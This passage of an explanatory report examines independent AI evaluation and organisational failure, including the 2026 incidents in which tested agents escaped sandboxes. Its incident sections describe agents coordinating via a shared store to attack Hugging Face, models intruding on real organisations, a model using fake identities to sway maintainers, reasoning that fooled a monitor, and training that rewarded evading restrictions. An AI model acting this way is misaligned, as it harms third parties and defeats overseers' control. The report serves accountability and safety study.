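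The usual proposal is a *safe harbour*, a promise not to punish research done in good faith. A criminal and a researcher may type the same prompt, so Brundage and colleagues would protect only those who follow established good practice, and they want the rules to leave no gap in liability. Researchers could still have their accounts suspended by mistake, but they could then appeal with a record of how they did the test.

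Employees who talk to outside evaluators may need protection too. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and the public record does not settle it. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If that fear is widespread, evaluators will learn less from interviews, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

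### Who pays the evaluator

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe that outside evaluations of leading models usually happen because the developer agreed to them or paid for them. Either way, the developer controls the terms. A paid evaluator has another reason to avoid offending the developer, who can hire someone else next time.

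Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly, although it says pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

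Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group. A damaging report could therefore cost Accenture more than the evaluation contract. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Four weeks after announcing the partnership, Anthropic set a similar condition in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which requires, among other things, that evaluators hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

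A company that pays for a test can also gain control over the questions. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed this only in December, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 percent, a record. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

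Epoch said that it should have negotiated harder for the right to disclose the arrangement, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke that agreement. The released version of o3 scored about 10 percent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The two tests differed in the version of the model, the computing power and the set of problems, so the gap in scores does not prove misconduct. But readers of the first score could not judge how much to trust it, because they did not know who had paid for the test.

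As an alternative, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. No single company could then punish a critical evaluator by withdrawing payment. But the developers would still supply the money, and if the Forum, which is their own association, also chose the evaluators, they could exclude critics together.

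A compulsory levy run by a public body would take the choice of evaluator away from developers but give politicians more influence over that choice. Donations avoid both problems but, according to the proposal, are unpredictable and too small for the work needed. Brundage and colleagues suggest safeguards that would help under any of these systems, such as compulsory disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between an auditor and a company it audits.

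### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring in *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge.

The companies then had to negotiate what the evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports. Ten days later Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo.

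The table takes METR's terms from Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Apollo's from the company statements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers |
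| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrowly defined ones, and METR can dispute them publicly | OpenAI can request them for confidential material, and Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
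| Veto over unfavourable findings | No | No, but Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to publish what employees tell it |

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic told Reuters that it requires this approval while new evaluators learn how its models work. The evaluation firm Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish findings. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

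The case for embedding evaluators is that they get better information. Apollo argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator can notice missing records and ask for them, as METR and Redwood did. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that bank examiners work for the state, and a bank can't choose them or send them away.

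Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may soften what they report. METR and Redwood's account of the Hugging Face investigation provides some evidence of this. They stood by their findings and said that no edit had removed anything else important to their conclusions. But they also said that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They felt this pressure even though OpenAI had no right to dictate their conclusions.

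Critics also doubt that OpenAI is giving assessors the access it pledged. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantial conversation with an employee who contacts it but is not on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, praised the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms fall short of what Altman promised.

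Kalkar and colleagues object more broadly that if people come to see evaluations on the developer's premises and under its terms as normal, they may stop expecting evaluations to serve anyone else, such as a hospital that wants to know whether a model is suitable for its patients. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that promote independent evaluation, so they also have a stake in how this market develops.

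Embedding evaluators helps them run tests and interpret the results, but makes them more dependent on the developer. It is still worthwhile if they can publish unfavourable findings and tell readers what the developer withheld. METR's terms at Anthropic, as written, meet that condition. SecureBio's do not, so readers should treat its reports as ones the developer agreed to release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about development. A right to publish cannot guarantee that influence.

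### The comparison with financial audits

In a financial audit, an outside accountant checks a company's accounts against published standards and signs an opinion. Investors who never see the company's books rely on that opinion, even though the company pays the accountant.

The Enron scandal showed the danger of letting auditors sell other services to the companies they audit. In 2000, the energy company paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed in 2001, after Andersen had approved accounts that concealed large debts. The next year, Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect auditors. Similar rules for AI would make it hard for Accenture to evaluate Anthropic while running a joint business with it.

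Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, thought the problem was more basic than fees. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he argued that auditors often check an organisation's procedures for controlling itself rather than the work it does. Organisations learn to keep the records that auditors want to see. The audit then reassures everyone, whether or not the work has improved, and when an audit fails, people usually demand more auditing.

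An AI auditor could produce the same kind of comfort by confirming that a developer has a safety policy, that a committee met before each release and that someone signed the minutes. All of that could be true even if nobody had tried hard to make the model misbehave. Power describes a tendency but does not show how often audits fail this way.

Brundage and colleagues warn that AI auditing could become a "checkbox exercise" and propose several safeguards. Auditors would choose their own measures and criteria instead of accepting the company's. They would examine models, computer systems and management together, and their conclusions would expire when important assumptions no longer held. A separate body, modelled on the one Congress created after the Enron scandal, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

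Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to show how much an auditor checked. Level 1 matches the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors would see more private information and take fewer statements on trust. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

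The levels address the worry about false comfort well, as long as people read them. A regulator who sees "level 1" knows the auditor could have missed a lie. The proposed accreditation body is a weaker answer, because it adds another layer of checking that could become routine. Several of Brundage's co-authors work at organisations that test AI models and could benefit if auditing spreads.

Unlike AI evaluation, finance also has detailed agreement about what to measure. Accountants have rules for when a sale counts as revenue, but AI evaluators have no comparable rule for when a reply counts as harmful. An auditor could therefore truthfully confirm that a developer met its own safety threshold, even though the developer would have missed it under another reasonable counting rule.

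### The first state laws

The September pledges are voluntary, and so is the White House accord that leading developers signed later that month. Three state laws go further, as Kalkar and colleagues describe them:

| Law | What it requires | Date |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Organisations that want state designation as independent verifiers must show expertise, independence and documented methods | Designation by 2028 |
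| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must register with the state | By 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of the most advanced models must undergo independent third-party audits of catastrophic risk every year | From 2028 |

California's SB 813 lets developers choose whether to hire a verifier. It may help buyers identify qualified verifiers, but a developer can avoid scrutiny by not hiring one. Illinois, by contrast, requires developers to undergo an audit. State legislators could still amend these laws before they take full effect. Congress also has proposals, including the FRONTIER AI Act, a July 2026 bill that would require federally licensed organisations to assess large developers every six months.

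Kalkar and colleagues criticise the emphasis on catastrophic risk and on the companies that build the largest models. An employer might use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and only the screening may need independent verification. An Illinois audit could find that the developer manages catastrophic risks well and still leave the employer without evidence that the model screens applicants fairly.

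## How testing organisations fail

In 2026, some tests that developers used to measure catastrophic risks caused harm themselves when the AI agents being tested broke into the systems of companies that weren't involved. Since the 1980s, sociologists have studied failures in hazardous work at nuclear plants, in the space programme and on aircraft carriers, and they disagree about what usually goes wrong.

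### Three accounts of organisational failure

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory of *normal accidents* after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, a lamp in the control room made it appear closed, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. Each fault was manageable on its own. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that such accidents are bound to happen now and then in systems with two properties. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. *Tight coupling* means that steps follow one another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Perrow distinguished these accidents from *component failures*, in which one part breaks and the consequences are easy to foresee.

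A test can be one of the parts that interact to cause a failure. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan describes how radar operators in New Jersey mistakenly reported a missile launch from Cuba on 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. The operators were running a test tape simulating an attack from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and the combination confused them.

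Diane Vaughan, another American sociologist, studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, whose O-ring seals Pinch used as an example of projection. She expected to find that managers had broken the rules, but people had mostly followed them. Engineers first saw damage to a seal after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, although the design allowed for none. They investigated, concluded that the seal had enough margin, and approved further flights. When damage appeared again, they thought they already understood it. In July 1985 a NASA manager formally restricted launches because of the seals, then waived the restriction for every flight up to Challenger.

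In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan described the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people in an organisation gradually come to accept signs they once treated as warnings. She also described *structural secrecy*, in which the division of work and the rules for reporting keep information from people who need it, even though nobody is hiding it.

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, began research on *high-reliability organisations* by asking why some organisations with dangerous technology have so few accidents. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear power station and aircraft carriers. Staff looked for small errors, checked one another's work and let the person who knew most take charge in an emergency, regardless of rank. When a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on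 the flight deck, the ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found it, and his superiors commended him the next day.

| Account | What an investigator should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | Small faults that combined in a way nobody had foreseen, with too little time to stop them | One familiar fault, or weeks in which staff could have stepped in |
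| Normalisation of deviance | Repeated warnings that staff saw, discussed and came to accept | Warnings that nobody saw, or that staff treated as emergencies |
| High-reliability research | Missing habits, such as checking the barriers or letting junior staff stop the work | An accident in an organisation that had these habits |

The high-reliability prediction is the easiest to confirm, because an investigator can find a neglected check after almost any accident. To show that the neglect helped cause the accident, the investigator has to compare the organisation with similar ones that had no accident.

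### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI built and ran the environment from which its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have so the test would show what the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work in its own *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, without internet access. But the sandboxes shared an internal store of software packages, and many used the same login for it.

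A general security tool monitored this environment, and on-call staff responded to its alerts. OpenAI also had programs that scanned models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had used them mainly on agents writing code for employees rather than on research runs. The table follows the chronology in OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | What staff could see | What they did |
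|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team noticed an agent leaving messages for others in the shared store, and some forbidden internet access | The report describes no response |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run and its improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The store went down, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | Took it offline, closed the flaw and told the software's maker |
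| 7 July | The rebuilt store was running | Resumed the cybersecurity evaluations |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | Asked, as a customer, whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–21 July | A new alert, which staff linked to Hugging Face the next day | Stopped ExploitGym, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed nothing until six days after the break-in ended, and took two more days to disclose it. Hugging Face announced the incident before OpenAI knew that its own test was the source.

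Perrow's first condition fits this case well. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had used the message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The benchmark contributed, since no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. OpenAI's agents were also unusually persistent. Unsolved tasks, persistent agents and a shared store might each have been tolerable alone, but together they let agents in supposedly separate tests look for a way round the scoring.

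Tight coupling fits the case less well. Events moved quickly once the attack began, but OpenAI had two weeks between the alert of 27 June and the first break-in. It had also shown it could interrupt the work when it took the store offline on 5 July.

The advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July look more like Vaughan's account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Its staff did respond to the July compromise, but they treated it as a software security fault and closed the flaw they had found. The agents were still ready to exploit such flaws, and within two days of the restart they had found another way out.

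Structural secrecy fits better. One team had seen the message board in May, and responders had traced it to ExploitGym on 27 June. Yet OpenAI says that in early July the board's existence was not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Each group had part of the information, but it had not reached the people who could have put it together.

Whether staff had also normalised the agents' behaviour depends on why they advised against stopping on 27 June. They may have seen agents do such things before and grown used to it, as the engineers Vaughan studied did with damaged seals. They may also have trusted the sandbox to contain the agents, or doubted their authority to halt someone else's experiment. To judge their decision fairly, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts they had received that month and rightly dismissed.

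### Anthropic, Irregular and an unchecked assumption

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records of 141,006 evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

Irregular, an outside security-testing company, built the environments. Anthropic wrote the instructions, which told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The environments did have internet access, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company noticed at the time.

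Anthropic acted quickly once it began its review on 23 July, but the earliest of the three incidents had happened in April, more than three months before. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the day the review began, identified the incidents on the 24th, notified Irregular and contacted the affected organisations on the 27th, and published its account on the 30th. The two organisations it could reach at first had not noticed anything.

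The search also missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other work, and found no further case as severe.

Some transcripts contained warnings in which a model wrote that the system it was attacking was real. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they happened but usually ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. If a reviewer had picked 1 percent of the 141,006 runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the six runs at issue would have been about 6 percent (1 − 0.99^6), rising to about 47 percent with a 10 percent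 sample.

Perrow would probably classify this incident as a component failure, because a connection that should have been closed was open, and a model told to attack computers attacked the ones it could reach. Vaughan's account depends mainly on staff seeing a problem and learning to accept it, and nothing in Anthropic's reports suggests that this happened.

Research on high-reliability organisations fits this failure best. Each company relied on an assumption about the other's work, and checking the connection before the first run could have exposed the mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". Its new conditions for outside testers seem to describe the habits that were missing. Under these conditions, testers should verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, confirm that the task has a solution, tell the model which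 systems are off limits, and monitor runs as they happen.

Anthropic's training work comes closer to the normalisation of deviance. Its automated checks flagged faulty training tasks, including some that rewarded cheating, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives. In spring 2026 the company was producing new training environments faster than it could vet them. Vaughan found similar production pressure at NASA. Anthropic does not report how many flags its reviewers dismissed or why, so the resemblance to NASA is only suggestive.

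Besides the Anthropic incident, ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular operated the environments behind an incident that Meta disclosed and a separate one involving OpenAI, and a Google case involved the same contractor. A shared supplier can carry one mistaken assumption into the tests of several competing developers, the kind of hidden connection Perrow warned about. But Irregular's presence in several cases does not prove it was careless, because a company that runs many of the industry's tests will be involved in many of its incidents. A fair comparison would need the number of evaluations it ran without trouble. The "misunderstanding" is also one party's description, and Irregular told Axios in July that its own investigation was still under way (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

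### Britain's test with the internet left on

The incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was different because the institute had deliberately given the models internet access. It ran agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models in a simulated network, with the companies' safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. In 10 of the 122 runs, the agents took actions that the institute had not authorised.

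ComplexDiscovery reported 19 such actions. In the most serious episode, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used invented identities to try to influence people who maintain real open-source software. AISI said the attempts failed, that it found no resulting harm and that no model had escaped its sandbox. Anthropic dates AISI's public report to 4 August.

AISI chose a more realistic test over a more controlled one, the same trade-off that the US aviation regulator faces with its bird tests. No barrier broke, so the case was neither a normal accident nor a component failure. An investigator guided by high-reliability research would ask who noticed during the ten runs that an agent had gone beyond its task, how soon they noticed, and whether they could end the run. Counting and publishing actions that did no harm is also a habit of high-reliability organisations.

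The 8 percent figure is not comparable with Anthropic's six runs in 141,006, because AISI counted every unsanctioned action, including failed attempts, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins. Most of Anthropic's runs also may never have had an open connection.

The cases also led to different changes. OpenAI is rebuilding the isolation of its research systems, and Anthropic changed the terms on which others may test its models. Those tests now have no internet access by default. If a test needs it, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted scope.

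### What the investigators could not examine

Most of what outsiders know about these organisations comes from the organisations themselves. The main exception is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's review of the Hugging Face attack. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, and the terms of their review excluded most of the questions that Perrow or Vaughan would ask.

OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, but Wijk and colleagues worked almost entirely with data from 7 July onwards, by which time the on-call staff had given their advice and the evaluations had restarted. They had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The effectiveness of the safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope. They took no payment and spoke in some depth to nine researchers, but could not run the research model behind most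 of the attack.

They also had to rely on AI to read their evidence, because three people could not read about 1,300 transcripts in six days when many were millions of words or word fragments long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their findings about the agents are therefore less certain than the precise numbers make them seem, and the findings reveal little about how OpenAI's staff made decisions.

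OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the independent one is 91 (Fortune, 2026). Vaughan had more than 100,000 pages of NASA documents, as well as interviews by government investigators, because a presidential commission and Congress had forced the release of the records. With only NASA's summary of the accident, she might have kept her first theory, that managers had broken the rules.

According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for earlier incidents. This access would answer most questions about the models. Anyone testing Vaughan's account would also need the messages that on-call staff exchanged on 27 June, their instructions for handling alerts, and the earlier alerts they had dismissed.

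METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents started on better terms. Anthropic agreed to share transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees give METR confidential information. The first agreement ran for eight weeks, and both sides could extend it. In early November, METR published a report on how Anthropic uses AI in its research, but that report was separate from METR's work on the hacking incidents (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

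### Were the models the main cause?

All three accounts attribute the failures to the organisation. A rival explanation is that the models were at fault, and that a well-behaved model would have stayed within the limits of the test however careless its testers were.

AISI's case supports this view, because its agents went beyond their task in an environment that was working as intended. Anthropic's experiments support it more directly. They used a simulated exercise that models could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 percent. The organisation and exercise were the same, so the difference came from the models. Anthropic cautions that models may behave differently in a simulation than on the real internet.

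Anthropic also changed its mind about its incidents. In July it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models, relying on the models' written statements that they believed they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and had been reckless. Mythos 5, for example, usually continued when researchers edited the record to make it more obvious that it was on the real internet, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The new conclusion reflects worse on Anthropic's models than the old one, which is a reason to take it seriously.

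There is also good evidence that the test's set-up matters. Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that customers get.

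The models' behaviour also has organisational causes, since developers choose how to train them. OpenAI and Anthropic both use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. OpenAI found that some of its training had rewarded agents for getting round restrictions, and that they did this more as training went on. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed training environments, and in simulations that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. This shows that flawed training can produce such behaviour, but not that it did so in Mythos 5. Anthropic found no single root cause for that model's biased reasoning.

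A break-in required both a model willing to attack and a route to a real target, so asking for the main cause makes sense only with a particular decision in mind. Whether a model attacks 80 or 30 percent of the time should matter to someone deciding which model to release. A tester with a run scheduled for tomorrow can't retrain the model but can check that the sandbox is sealed, and should do so even if the attack rate is 30 percent.

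Organisational accounts are most useful for explaining why the failures lasted. The models' behaviour explains why agents attacked Hugging Face, but not why an evaluation continued after responders had traced a security alert to it. However, a model's behaviour can also help a failure last. One of Anthropic's new monitoring programs would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor, too, to treat the environment as simulated.

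### Who can stop a test

Developers stopped work after the incidents. OpenAI halted ExploitGym on 20 July and blocked anyone from running it again. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models involved, and on 25 July the company ended training and use of the main one. On 29 July it shut down another version it had missed. Carrying out the stop took longer than ordering it because staff first had to find every place the models were running. OpenAI is now building tools to halt an evaluation across the whole company.

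In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that staff assessed other work case by case and that much of it stayed paused until they had moved it to more secure systems. The company prioritised safety research, which was sensible because a pause in testing also interrupts the work that shows whether a model is dangerous.

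Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some of that work had not resumed by the end of August. In April, before it knew of any break-in, it had already voluntarily frozen changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them.

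These were decisions by a company about a whole programme, but on 27 June on-call staff had to decide at night whether to stop a single run. OpenAI now plans to "clarify decision rights" for pausing work after such incidents, which suggests that those rights had not been clear enough.

OpenAI's new procedure puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. On the night before the Challenger launch, the engineers had to show that flying was unsafe, and they did not have enough data to do it. Under OpenAI's rule for its most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert of 27 June was genuine, so staff would have been expected to pause under this rule.

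Fortune (2026) describes the pause as automatic, but according to OpenAI's own report, the company expects people to pause the work. In August it was still developing a system that would end an evaluation if nobody answered. A rule that relies on a tired employee to halt a colleague's expensive experiment works only if that employee expects the company's support. The seaman on the Carl Vinson got a commendation, and how OpenAI treats the first person to stop a run over a false alarm will be better evidence of whether its rule works than the wording is.

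Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the company's pause. She argued that developers need to take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they choose to or have to. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), however, nothing guarantees that they will.

Outsiders had much less power to stop anything. AISI could end the runs it conducted itself, but Hugging Face could only defend its own systems against an attacker it had not identified. Embedded evaluators may now notice warnings sooner, but they are there only because the developers invited them. OpenAI decided for itself when to stop its largest training run and when it was safe to continue. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

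## Interviewing and observing evaluators

To find out why OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June, a researcher would have to ask them or have watched them work that night. Researchers ask such questions in *interviews*, and they practise *ethnography* when they spend time with a group and watch its ordinary work. Both methods are *qualitative*, meaning that the researcher mainly analyses words and actions rather than measurements.

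Two studies of AI evaluation each used interviews with 19 people. In *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) asked whether benchmark scores inform people's decisions. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked how teams evaluate the products they build on language models.

### The question and the way in

Interviews are useful for studying how people reason, such as how a product manager decides that a score is good enough, but they are a poor way to measure quantities. Hardy and colleagues wanted to know, among other things, "to what extent" benchmarks affect decisions. Their nineteen interviews can show how benchmarks affect decisions but not how often. The wording of a question can also bias the answers. Van der Maden and colleagues asked what practitioners "describe as their main challenges", so a team with few problems had little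 to report.

Researchers then have to choose whether to approach an employer or its staff. An employer can give them access to meetings, documents and whole teams. But it may choose who talks, and staff may be careful if they expect their manager to read the results. People who talk in a private capacity can be franker, but the researcher usually gets only one account per organisation and no documents to compare it with. Both research teams approached individuals, through professional networks and social media.

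### Whom to interview

There is no public register of AI evaluators, so researchers usually recruit people whose jobs differ in ways that matter to the research question. Hardy and colleagues interviewed three people in policy, eight in product work and eight in research. They also asked participants to suggest others, a method called *snowball sampling*. This method reaches people the researchers don't know, but participants may recommend friends who think as they do. The group had 16 men, two women and one person of unspecified gender, all in the United States. Only a few had decided against using benchmarks, so the study has less evidence about their reasons.

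Inviting people at random doesn't solve the problem, because they can decline. In *Who cares about testing?*, Swillus, Hoda and Zaidman (2025) studied why software developers do or don't test their code. They wrote to around 100 randomly chosen people who had posted questions about testing on Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, but only four of the study's 19 participants came from that group.

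### What five interviews can show

A small sample is often enough to show that an experience exists. If 30 percent of practitioners have seen a benchmark score delay a release, the chance that none of five randomly chosen practitioners has seen it is 0.7^5, or about 17 percent. Five interviews would therefore have about an 83 percent chance of including at least one person who has.

| Share of practitioners with the experience | Chance of meeting it in 5 random interviews | Chance in 19 random interviews |
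|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 41% | 86% |
| 5% | 23% | 62% |

Real interviews rarely meet the assumptions behind these figures. If the five people work in one team and have all had the same experiences, five interviews reveal no more than one, and the chance in the first row falls from 83 to 30 percent. If the five are chosen at random but half the people with the experience keep quiet about it, perhaps because of a confidentiality agreement, the chance is 56 percent.

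An interview sample can reveal an experience and still misrepresent how common it is. Suppose 30 percent of practitioners have seen a release delayed because of an evaluation score, and they are twice as likely as others to accept an interview because they have a story to tell. They would then make up about 46 percent of the participants. Recruiting more people in the same way would not correct the error.

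Van der Maden and colleagues stopped interviewing people when new interviews mostly repeated what they had already heard, but repetition may only mean that the researchers have exhausted one circle of contacts.

### Asking, recording and protecting people

All three teams used *semi-structured* interviews, in which the researcher brings a list of open questions but can follow up on unexpected answers. A fixed questionnaire would make the answers easier to compare but would miss anything its writer had not thought of. Swillus and colleagues favoured questions beginning with words like "what", "when" and "how". A participant can answer "Do you use benchmarks to make decisions?" with just a yes, while "When did a score last change a decision?" prompts them to describe an event.

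Researchers usually test their interview questions first. Hardy and colleagues tried theirs on three people and reworded the unclear ones. Swillus and colleagues also revised their questions after each round of interviews. This let them follow up in later interviews on what earlier ones had revealed, but a subject may be missing from an early interview because nobody asked about it.

Before agreeing to take part, participants need to know what the study is for, who will hear the recording and how they can withdraw. Removing their names may not protect them in a small field. Hardy and colleagues list each participant's gender, area and role, so a colleague might recognise the only nurse among them. But readers need some detail to judge the evidence. Two quotations in the paper carry the labels R4 and R8, which do not appear in the list of participants, so readers cannot tell who is speaking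 or whether the same person appears elsewhere under another label.

A recording preserves people's exact words and lets a second researcher check the first one's interpretation. It can also make people more guarded, especially about their employer. Taking notes is less intrusive, but the researcher has to decide what matters before the analysis begins.

### From transcript to theme

*Coding* means attaching short labels to passages so researchers can compare them across interviews. Hardy and colleagues picked out 521 passages from 141,702 words of transcript and developed 85 codes in 13 categories.

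A participant in van der Maden and colleagues' study worked on a chatbot that answered questions from customers' documents. Her team measured "groundedness", or how well the answers followed from those documents. She asked what the team would do about a score of 0.5, and the best answer she got was that they would "monitor for trends". When she asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody answered. One researcher might code this as "no plan for a bad score", which suggests that the team did not know how to use the result, and another might code it as "developers avoid commitment", which suggests that the team did not want to use it.

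Van der Maden and colleagues report using *reflexive thematic analysis*, a method developed by the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke. Analysts read the transcripts closely, code them, group the codes into possible themes, check the themes against the transcripts, then define each theme and write it up. "Reflexive" means that they treat their own background as part of the analysis and examine how it affects their reading. Two careful analysts may therefore produce different themes, which Braun and Clarke do not consider a mistake.

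In practice the team combined a reflexive approach with a shared codebook. Two researchers coded three interviews separately, agreed on the codebook and then divided up the remaining interviews. Braun and Clarke are sceptical of fixed codebooks in reflexive work, and of stopping when interviews become repetitive. The combination is reasonable, but it makes the study's counts harder to interpret. A statement that 17 people had the same problem is reliable only if both coders applied the label in the same way, and the team reports no measure of their agreement.

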